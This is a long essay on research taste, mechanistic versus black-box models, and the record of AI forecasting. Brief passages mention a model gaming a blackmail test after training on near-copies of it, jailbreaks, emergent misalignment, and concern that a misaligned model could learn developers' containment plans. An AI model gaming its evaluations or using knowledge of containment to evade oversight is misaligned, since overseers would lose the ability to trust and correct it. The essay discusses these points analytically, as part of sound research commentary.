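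They still differed on how broad an inside view should be. Nanda wanted to understand his own specialty in detail and was content to defer on much of the rest. Shah answered that a broader view helps with choosing a specialty, which is itself an important decision. But he thought it reasonable to choose a field by deferring to others and then build a model of only that field.

Shah could not immediately think of anyone who did great independent safety research without an inside view, and Nanda agreed. Both are experienced researchers, so their testimony is some evidence, but it doesn't establish that the inside view caused the good work. Anyone who does independent research for years will end up with a detailed view of the subject, whether or not that view helped.

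### How researchers acquire taste

Nanda returned to the subject in 2025 and argued that taste is largely learned, although talent plays a part. He compared learning it to training a neural network, which performs poorly at first and improves with examples. Tactical judgment improves much faster than strategic judgment because researchers get more examples to learn from. A researcher finds out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait months or years to find out whether the problem was worth choosing.

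A mentor can help a researcher develop taste faster. Nanda advises predicting what the mentor will say before asking, then working out the reason for every surprise. He also recommends writing down predictions about one's own projects and reviewing them afterwards. Papers supply more examples, but the sample is biased because failures often go unpublished. He thinks that with enough practice, a researcher's conceptual framework should come to feel like a gears-level model of what makes a project work or fail. He warns that people generally become convinced of their intuitions long before those intuitions are correct.

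If Nanda is right about feedback, experience makes researchers good at designing experiments rather than at choosing an agenda, which is the choice Bob faces. Someone with ten years in the field may have designed hundreds of experiments but chosen only a handful of agendas, and may still not know how most of those choices turned out. Bob therefore has less reason to trust his own model, and also less reason to defer to Alice. Nanda suggests asking of any expert whether they would find out if they were wrong. He is more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians learn whether their proofs work. When alignment researchers judge which agenda will reduce the risk from AI, the feedback they get is closer to that of the philosophers.

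Their opinions can also change quickly. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah recalled that two or three years earlier people had liked the idea of adding alignment research to AI models' training data, so that the models would understand alignment better and could help with the research. By the time of the interview, opinion had moved to nearly the opposite policy, filtering such text out. People worried that it might teach a model to adopt the character of a malicious AI, and that a misaligned model would learn in detail how developers planned to contain it. Both policies had a plausible mechanism, and a newcomer who deferred to the experts would have received nearly opposite advice depending on the year.

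### What a model costs to build

Bob also has to spend time on his model before it helps him. In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, Wentworth compares this time to a capital investment that becomes worthwhile through reuse. For example, people usually solve a maze by trying a path and turning back at dead ends, but they could instead look for a long chain of walls with a single gap in it. Any shortest route between two points on opposite sides of that chain must pass through the gap. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze, so it is a poor use of time for someone who needs only one route, but it shortens every later search through the same maze.

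Wentworth also argues that a mechanistic model can be reused when a project fails. If a drug company tests thousands of chemicals against some marker of a disease and none of them works, it has nothing to build on. Knowing which factors in the disease cause which others would help it with the next attempt and perhaps with related diseases.

Wentworth accepts that knowledge can be useful without an explanation. People in South America, where manioc comes from, developed laborious ways of preparing the root that remove its cyanide, without knowing the chemistry. When the Portuguese took the plant to Africa, they left out the steps that seemed pointless, and people who ate a lot of it over many years fell ill. The traditional recipes were black-box knowledge, so they gave people no way to check a new recipe or breed safer plants, but scientists could do both once they had identified the cyanide.

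Wentworth calls gears-level knowledge permanent, which is true of a maze with fixed walls but may not be true of AI models, which developers replace every few months. A detailed map of one network may be of little use for the next, while an account of how training produces a certain kind of failure could stay useful much longer. The value of gears-level knowledge also depends on how much time is left. Wentworth contrasts a thousand-year-old vampire, who should care only about lasting knowledge, with a startup that has six months of money and needs quick results. Researchers who expect very powerful AI soon are in the startup's position.

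In *When Gears Go Wrong*, a short talk from 2020, the entrepreneur Matt Goldenberg (who posts as mr-hire) questioned how often building a deep model is worth the effort. He mostly agreed with Wentworth, but he builds deep models only of his main field and of the most important problems he is working on. For anything else, he thinks it is enough to know what kinds of problem a theory applies to and what kinds of solution it produces. Someone who knows that much about game theory can recognise when it would help, then find an expert or learn just the part they need. He reckons this gives 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort, though that is only a rule of thumb.

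His audience raised two objections. Ben Pace suggested that a few core abstractions carry over between fields, so each new model takes less work to build than the last. Phil Hazelden doubted that someone who knew only a theory's inputs and outputs could tell whether it would help with a new problem. Goldenberg granted some of this and admitted he was partly playing devil's advocate. When Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, asked which experiment would show how much gears-level models matter, Goldenberg proposed studying people who are good at solving problems. He conceded that this would reveal an effective method but not necessarily the best one.

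Goldenberg and Shah disagree less than they seem to. Goldenberg's rule favours a detailed model of a researcher's own specialty, which is the case that interests Shah. It gives less support to the broad inside view that Shah recommends for choosing the specialty, because a newcomer would have to model every candidate field and would then use only one of the models.

The value of better ideas also depends on whether a team is short of them. Shah told Wiblin that his team at Google DeepMind already had plenty of ideas, and that the harder part was getting them into the product. A single AI model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change made for safety can unexpectedly interfere with the other requirements. The team's needs had shifted from people who wanted to find the ideal idea toward people who would carry out the obvious one. Shah still thought taste mattered, for example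 in building good tests without overfitting to them.

### Whether experts can pick the better idea

So far, the case for research taste has rested on argument and experience. Several recent studies test part of that case by asking people or AI models to predict which of two research ideas will work better. Good predictions would save much effort. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), AI agents that run machine learning experiments spend a large share of their time and computing power on ideas that don't help.

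In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers. Each pair came from one paper that had compared both ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on more of them. Predictors had to pick the winner from a description of the goal and both ideas, without seeing the results. The team's own predictor was the language model GPT-4.1, trained further on 6,000 older pairs and able to search for related papers.

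To measure how well people do, the researchers recruited 25 experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. The experts worked in groups of five on 45 of the pairs, with each group assigned a topic its members knew. They spent about nine minutes on each judgment.

| Predictor, on the same 45 pairs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 60.0% |
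| Tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, no better than chance. The tuned model was right on 29, only two more than the best experts, although picking those experts with hindsight favored them. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. This is good evidence that experts find this kind of prediction hard, but weaker evidence of how far ahead the model is. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, which the experts did not attempt, the tuned model scored 77%.

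Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if five people each chose by tossing a coin. These experts shared little research taste, at least for judgments made in nine minutes from a written summary, whereas in practice researchers can run a small experiment and change their minds.

The most accurate predictor was itself a black box, trained only on which ideas had won. When the team instead trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy was only 48%, probably because the model had written its own examples of reasoning and they were often unsound. The black-box predictor was right on 21 of 33 unpublished ideas (63.6%). That is too few cases to rule out luck, but such tests take a lot of work, since people had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea.

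A follow-up in May 2026 showed that the predictor need not be large. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It chose the better idea in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. Both studies presented each pair in both orders and counted only answers that were right both times, so a model that guessed separately each time would score about 25%.

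The skill transferred only partly. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the small model's score fell to 45.7%, level with GPT-5. A version that had learned to give reasons before answering scored slightly higher there, at 49.1%, and 67.5% on Wen's pairs. But its reasons had often shrunk to remarks like "this idea is more recent", even though neither description gave a date. The predictor from Mule and colleagues that transferred best to new material also gave almost no explanation of why ideas succeed.

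Ranking a list of finished ideas is closer to forecasting, as when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, than to finding a remedy. A laboratory with a hundred written proposals and a fixed benchmark could reasonably use a model that predicts benchmark results to choose which proposals to try first. It would still need someone to write the proposals and choose the benchmark.

Experience with a particular kind of experiment seems to help a good deal in choosing what to try next. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses more than 2,600 records of real experiments from nine research settings. When language models had knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation between their predicted rankings of untried changes and the actual rankings rose by 0.27 (1 is perfect agreement). When the models used that knowledge to choose which experiments to run, the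 best improvement they found was 15.8% larger. Knowledge from other settings still made it 11.6% larger. This fits Wentworth's claim that understanding is valuable because it can be reused, although a list of what had worked before might produce the same gain without any understanding.

### Judging experiments, and judging problems

A single prediction from a written summary captures little of how research works. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it measures the last two. Jaffe and Sherburn give a person or an AI model one of eight problems in AI development. The participant proposes experiments, a separate AI agent runs them, and the participant reads the results and decides what to try next. Because the same agent writes all the code, differences in participants' programming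 skill should not affect the score.

They measure taste by how little computing time a participant needs to reach a given result. The best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best human attempt at each problem (a ratio of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At least two of the 24 experts had attempted each problem. AI did much better here than the untrained language models did in Wen's study, and this result concerns real experiments.

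But Jaffe and Sherburn fixed each problem in advance and chose problems where feedback is quick and success is easy to verify. They tested what Nanda calls tactical taste. An AI model could do very well on all eight problems and still not help Bob choose between robustness and impact regularization.

The studies that predict winners have the same limit, because they also take the goal as given. No benchmark compares robustness with impact regularization. Even within one topic, a win may be weak evidence of improved safety. One example in Wen's study compares two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting an AI model to break its safety rules. The better jailbreak is the one that succeeds more often, but whether finding it makes anybody safer depends on what defenders learn from it and who else uses it. Benchmarks also measure today's AI systems, while many alignment researchers worry mostly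 about later ones. A method can also win by improving the score without improving the behaviour that the score was meant to measure, as happened when Anthropic trained a model on near-copies of its blackmail test.

Alignment researchers can seldom check a proposal against an outcome, so a test of their taste has to rely on their opinions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 AI-written research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to machine learning in general, using 1,099 proposals and peer reviewers' soundness scores.

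When two proposals answered the same question, the safety researchers agreed on the better one 53% of the time before discussion and 49% of the time after it. Agreement reached 68% only when Baig and colleagues kept just the judgments that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence. They then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and included pairs of proposals on different questions. On the resulting 92 pairs, they estimated that the researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time, and the best AI model matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

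So researchers can often agree about a large difference in quality but not about a small one. Some of their disagreements came from misreading a proposal. Others were about how well a technique would work, a question a mechanistic model should help to answer. Nobody carried out the proposals, so even the 77% measures only agreement, and Wen's study showed that the majority view among experts can be no more accurate than chance. If Bob asked Alice and one of her colleagues to choose between two good proposals on the same question, they might well disagree.

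## How well each kind of evidence has forecast AI

People who defend mechanistic models as guides to action usually concede that trends, base rates and expert opinion forecast better. Most of the evidence for this comes from politics and economics, where researchers have tracked the accuracy of forecasts for decades. The record on AI is shorter, and some kinds of black-box evidence have done much better than others.

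### Experts with one big theory

Over almost twenty years, Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as the stability of states and the growth of emerging markets, and he published the results in a 2005 book. According to the summary in *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models.

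Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, describes how the experts divided their confidence among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. They did barely better than someone who gives each outcome a one-third chance. Predicting that the recent past would continue was more accurate than the experts' forecasts, and more elaborate statistical models beat them by a wide margin. The experts were no more accurate in their own specialty than outside it.

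Good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock called people who explain many things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas "foxes". The foxes were more accurate. After a surprising outcome, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock, hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts.

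Tetlock's hedgehogs applied a grand theory, such as Marxism or libertarianism, to many subjects. Having a gears-level model doesn't by itself make someone a hedgehog, since a mechanic can know one gearbox well without making claims about anything else. Collins also points out that the experts were filling in a survey and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. So the study is good evidence for simple extrapolation and against sweeping theories, but it didn't compare base rates with careful models of particular systems.

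One of Tetlock's exercises is more directly relevant to detailed models. He asked experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the possibilities into finer scenarios involving elections, a referendum and the state of the economy. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they totaled 1.58 on average, and 2.09 for foxes. When the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Imagining how something might happen made it seem more likely, and people who forecast AI by writing scenarios may make the same mistake.

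Tetlock's team later won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013. The tournament had more than 200 questions, most of them about events less than a year away. The team's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues credit the team's success to selecting good forecasters, training them against common biases, teamwork, and above all better ways of combining forecasts. They also put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they named *superforecasters*, into elite teams. None of these comparisons tested whether a forecaster should reason from past cases or from mechanisms.

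Evidence about longer periods is scarce. In *How feasible is long range forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts of ten years or more and found most of them too vague to score, usually with no stated probability. One exception is a set of forecasts from 1988 and 1997, which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored up to 25 years later in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. So expertise can help over long periods, at least on a subject that changes slowly, but AI changes quickly.

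### The persuasion tournament

The largest scored comparison that includes AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, who made forecasts and then tried to persuade one another. By the time of the organisers' first scoring, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

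| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters, who have the best general forecasting records, underestimated it more than experts did. The experts may have come closer because they expected faster technical progress in general, rather than because their detailed knowledge helped them. They also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. For 2024, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50,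 but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did.

Across all the questions with answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The institute attributes the success of the simple rules partly to questions about rare events that did not occur and about quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores were neither, and the no-change rule would have failed on them, so the overall result doesn't show that the simple rules would also have won on AI alone.

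The tournament also asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert said 6% and the median superforecaster said 1%. The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose long-term forecasts to believe, but so far that accuracy has had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risk.

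### Checking the reasons as well as the score

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published his reasons along with his forecasts, so readers could check both. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. The forecasters expected the best MATH score in mid-2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. In July 2022 he made his own forecasts for June 2023. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better than he did.

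The Hypermind forecasters were wrong again on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5%. Steinhardt had objected at the time that this was too low, because combining the techniques behind two existing AI models would already give about 74.2%. With this small piece of mechanistic reasoning, he identified an error in the crowd forecast before the outcome was known.

For MATH, he had listed ways the score might improve and estimated how much each would add. His estimates totalled about 14 percentage points, and the score rose by about 18. Most of the improvements on his list happened, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data, and he did not consider that the next record-holder might have less specialised mathematical training than the last. He judged his reasoning "good but not great". He also noted that a forecast can be accurate for the wrong reasons, for example by crediting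 better prompts for a gain that came from larger models. With only two outcomes, this example shows how to test a mechanistic forecast but gives little evidence of how accurate such forecasts are.

### The trend in task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides the best-known trend in AI capabilities. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model's *time horizon* is how long these people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, METR reported that the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and that this had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that continued, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within about five years. METR also noted that the most recent doublings had taken closer to four months.

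A one-hour horizon would grow in nine months to about 2 hours 25 minutes at the slower of these two rates and about 4 hours 45 minutes at the faster one. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after the one-hour model, had a measured horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. This matched the faster trend almost exactly, although METR's margin of error ran from under two hours to over twenty.

The time horizon is black-box evidence, since METR measures only what AI models can do. But a forecaster who uses it has to choose which part of the record to extend, and can't decide that from past scores alone. A forecaster might prefer the recent, faster trend because developers had begun to train AI models to reason at length before answering. That reason is a causal explanation, and a forecaster who expected the gain from this training to run out soon would have chosen the slower trend.

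Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar point about economic growth on the podcast The Inside View. He argued that reasoning from past cases can itself predict strange outcomes, because many trends lead to them if they simply continue. He thought this was enough reason to watch the next few decades carefully, but that a confident prediction also required a gears-level model of what was driving the trends.

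### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, a 2020 draft written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, shows how a causal model can depend on the trends it uses. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train an AI model that would transform the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computation needed for training from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up or the amount evolution used to produce brains. She then projected the price of computing, the most anyone would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed.

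The median answer was around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Nobody can score either date yet, but some of the inputs can be checked. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that for language models the requirement had halved about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years reduces the requirement by a factor of 4, while halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 180.

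Critics also argued that the model's structure was flawed, which would make the model wrong even with perfect inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of alignment research, argued in 2021 that the amount of computation biology uses is weak evidence of how much engineers will need, because they will use different methods.

Forecasters also disagree widely about the inputs, so two people who agree on how AI progress works could still differ by decades on when advanced AI will arrive. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares estimates from the persuasion tournament with those that Epoch used in another compute-based model. Epoch estimated that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' figures implied 6% to 11%. After five years, spending would be about 4 to 26 times as high on Epoch's figures, but less than twice as high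 on the superforecasters'.

### AI 2027 and its updates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, with numbers, how AI systems might take over AI research and produce superintelligence during 2027. One of the models behind it extended METR's trend to estimate when AI could replace human programmers. Another estimated how much faster research would then go.

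The extension was controversial. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon after 40 months, however short the horizon was at the start. A physicist who writes under the name titotal raised this objection in 2025 and argued that the available data could not justify such a curve. The forecasters have since acknowledged much of the difficulty. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls the time-horizon method serviceable but says it has "huge weaknesses": it isn't clear which horizon, if any, would be long enough to replace programmers, and people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up.

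In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events. They estimated that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. Some of the individual results were:

| Question | Forecast in AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
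| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The group graded its own predictions, and the grade depended on how it weighted them. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% in February. Progress on time horizons matched a typical run of the April 2025 model, but was only two thirds as fast as the group's original published curve, which contained an error.

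A separate survey offers a rough comparison for the programming test. Its respondents expected 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81%, so they were also too optimistic. They underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half, while the scenario came close on OpenAI's revenue. On these two questions, the detailed scenario did about as well as the survey or better.

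The group's later forecasts moved in both directions. By late 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace programmers was late 2029, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such AI would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

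Their main reason was a METR study of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reported that METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, though other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. METR stressed that this was very uncertain, and its public report omitted the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the explanation.

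From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. That would put the speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, their own causal model had estimated the chance of a speed-up that large by November at below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

They responded by extending several simple trends, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027 or to mid-2028. They also filtered the old model's runs, keeping only those in which AI had produced the observed speed-up, and got a median of February 2027. Unlike a straight line, the filtered model has the advantage of including the feedback from faster AI research to AI that speeds up research further. But it relies on runs that were very unlikely under the original model, and the group had reached no firm conclusion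 about why that model was wrong. If the error came from a missing component, selecting the runs that happen to fit would not correct it.

### Few clean comparisons

Most of these methods mix black-box evidence with claims about causes:

| Method | Black-box evidence | Claim about parts or causes |
|---|---|---|
| No-change and trend rules | Recent values | None |
| Extending METR's trend | Test results over time | Why one stretch of the trend will last |
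| Steinhardt's forecasts | Past benchmark scores | How much each technique will add |
| Biological anchors | Prices, spending, algorithmic progress | How much computation training needs |
| AI 2027 and later models | Time horizons, reported speed-ups | How AI speeds up AI research |

The superforecasters and experts do not fit in the table because each forecaster could use any method. When the trend rule is more accurate than they are, the forecasts it beats may have been based on other trends as well as on mechanistic models.

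The causal models in the table also don't test the alignment researchers' claim, because they describe a different system. Their parts are computing power, money, algorithms and researchers. They don't cover what happens inside a network when it learns to deceive, or which gap in its training data leads to blackmail. A forecaster could be badly wrong about the date of superintelligence and still have a correct gears-level model of a training failure, or the reverse.

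### Forecasts are getting cheaper

Researchers can now largely leave black-box forecasting to machines. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting bots compete with ten professional human forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots scored 20 points per question below the humans. In spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points over 99 questions, which was no longer statistically significant. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points by summer, although four of the ten humans still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 using a separate test, ForecastBench, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

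The Metaculus questions concerned events a few months away, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and only some were about AI. Metaculus instructs its own bots to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and what could lead to a yes or a no, and to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The last assumption works well for Tesla's deliveries but would have been misleading for the MATH benchmark in 2022. By one count from 2024, Metaculus's crowd forecasts were less accurate on AI questions, with a mean squared error of 0.182 compared with 0.11 overall. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

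### Are the reasons worth more than the number?

Some professional forecasters think their field should produce models rather than just probabilities. A good forecaster builds small models to reach an answer, but platforms usually publish only the combined probability, so most of the reasoning is lost. Tournaments make this worse by asking 30 or more questions at once, which rewards a quick estimate on each. Someone who receives only the number can't check the facts behind it or revise it when one of them changes. The number is also little help in changing the outcome. A political campaign that knows its chance of winning still needs a model of voters to decide where to advertise.

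This is the alignment researchers' argument in another setting, and Steinhardt's case against the Hypermind median supports it. A reader could check his claim about combining two techniques without trusting him. But checking his reasons against events took extra work, because he had to go back a year later and compare each one with what had happened. Few forecasters do this, so there is little evidence that the reasons behind accurate forecasts are accurate.

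A good forecasting record shows that something in the method works, but the forecaster may be mistaken about what. Metaculus is cautious about explanations for this reason. It published the maker's description of its winning bot's design but declined to present any part of it as the cause of the bot's success. It also warned that some of the lessons bot makers offered one another were probably misperceptions, because many makers had no way to run controlled tests.

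In the persuasion tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. But the median of a hundred forecasts has no single chain of reasoning behind it, and the forecasters may have given incompatible reasons for similar numbers. The most accurate forecast may therefore come without a coherent model.

Sharing reasons doesn't reliably lead people to agree either. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people look for the questions behind their disagreement about AI risk. After long discussion, one group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics put it at 0.12%, barely changed from about 0.1% at the start. The participants did identify questions with answers due by 2030 that ought to change their minds. Those questions are more useful to a researcher than an average of the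 two estimates.

### Dates, kinds of failure and remedies

Nearly all the scored forecasts are about how capable AI will be and when. A predicted date helps a researcher decide whether to begin a long project, but not which failure to study.

There are far fewer scored forecasts of what will go wrong. Some descriptions in AI 2027 come close. It predicted that AI agents in 2025 would be impressive in principle but unreliable in practice and would struggle to find many users, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this largely right. But such descriptions are vague enough to be graded generously, and they concern ordinary product failures. On a question closer to alignment, experts failed to foresee emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow further training on a narrow set of bad examples. Nobody has scored base rates, experts and mechanistic models on enough such questions to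 say which kind of evidence forecasts the answers best.

The concession is therefore well supported for short-term questions about politics and the economy, and for quantities that follow a steady trend. Extrapolating trends has predicted AI capabilities well when the forecaster chose the right period to extrapolate from, but the superforecasters did worse than people who knew the subject. The concession is still mostly an assumption for the failures that alignment researchers most want to prevent.

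Better records of the same kind would not show which remedies work, because they concern what Pearl calls seeing rather than doing. The same is true of conditional forecasts. Forecasters might correctly predict fewer incidents at companies that monitor their AI agents closely, even if the real cause is that careful companies also train their models better.

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast has this limit. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though in the same post the project urges companies and governments to do so. If AI replaces the best researchers in 2027 without a slowdown, the forecast will have been right, but it won't show what a slowdown would have achieved. The forecast can't be scored if a slowdown does happen, because its condition won't have been met.

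## Tests of the claim outside AI

Laboratory experiments, drug development and economic policy provide records of what happened when people changed a system, with or without a model of its parts. Unlike forecasting records, these can show which remedies work, so they provide evidence on whether such a model helps people choose them.

### Better wheels without better theories

Wentworth's *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* uses an experiment with a wheel to illustrate how people can improve a device without understanding how it works. Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, ran the experiment in Lille with three colleagues and published it in 2019. The wheel rolls down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of its four spokes has a weight that slides to one of 12 positions, so there are 12⁴ = 20,736 possible settings.

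The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and its centre of mass. Weights close to the axle keep the moment of inertia low, so the wheel spins up easily. Extra weight at the top and on the downhill side shifts the centre of mass and gives the wheel a better start. The best wheel is a compromise, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia.

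Seventy students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and passed the last two settings, with their speeds, to the next student. After the attempts, each student took a test of understanding, looking at ten pairs of wheels and saying which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Someone who guessed would get 3.3 right on average.

| | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain |
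|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Correct answers out of ten | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so four handovers closed roughly 70% of the gap to that speed. Speed rose by 5.4 metres per hour with each student (95% interval 1.6 to 9.0), while the test score changed by −0.04 (−0.34 to 0.25).

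In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both properties. Students who inherited a theory about inertia understood inertia better than students without a theory, but understood the centre of mass worse. Theories about the centre of mass had the reverse effect. This is probably because students mostly built the kind of wheel their theory recommended and so never saw the other property at work. The gain and the loss cancelled out with only two properties, but probably wouldn't in a system with dozens.

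Although the students worked by trial and error and did badly on the test, they had some sense of which settings were worth trying. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, pointed out that they avoided adjustments that would have reduced both acceleration and speed.

### Disputes about the result

A team in Lyon repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did rise along with speed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak's account of the Lyon replication, attributes the original failure to find a rise to a flaw in the test. One of the three possible answers, "no difference", was never correct, so students who assumed that all three were equally common would have got about a third of the questions wrong for that reason alone. The Lyon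 team wrote longer tests without that option. The objection is fair, but such a flaw should shrink a rise in understanding by about a third rather than remove it.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. They scored each participant's written theory from 0 to 4. Over the first four positions in the chain, the average score rose by 0.39 per person (0.18 to 0.61), and higher scores were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the paired-wheel test were unrelated to theory scores or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measures the wrong skill, because participants practise building wheels but are tested on comparing them.

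Their evidence does show that people can learn something the test misses, but not that the theories made the wheels faster. Each participant inherited a theory and two settings, so the theories and the wheels could both improve along the chain without either causing the other to improve. The paired-wheel test is also more relevant to choosing an intervention, because participants had to predict what would happen if the weights were somewhere else.

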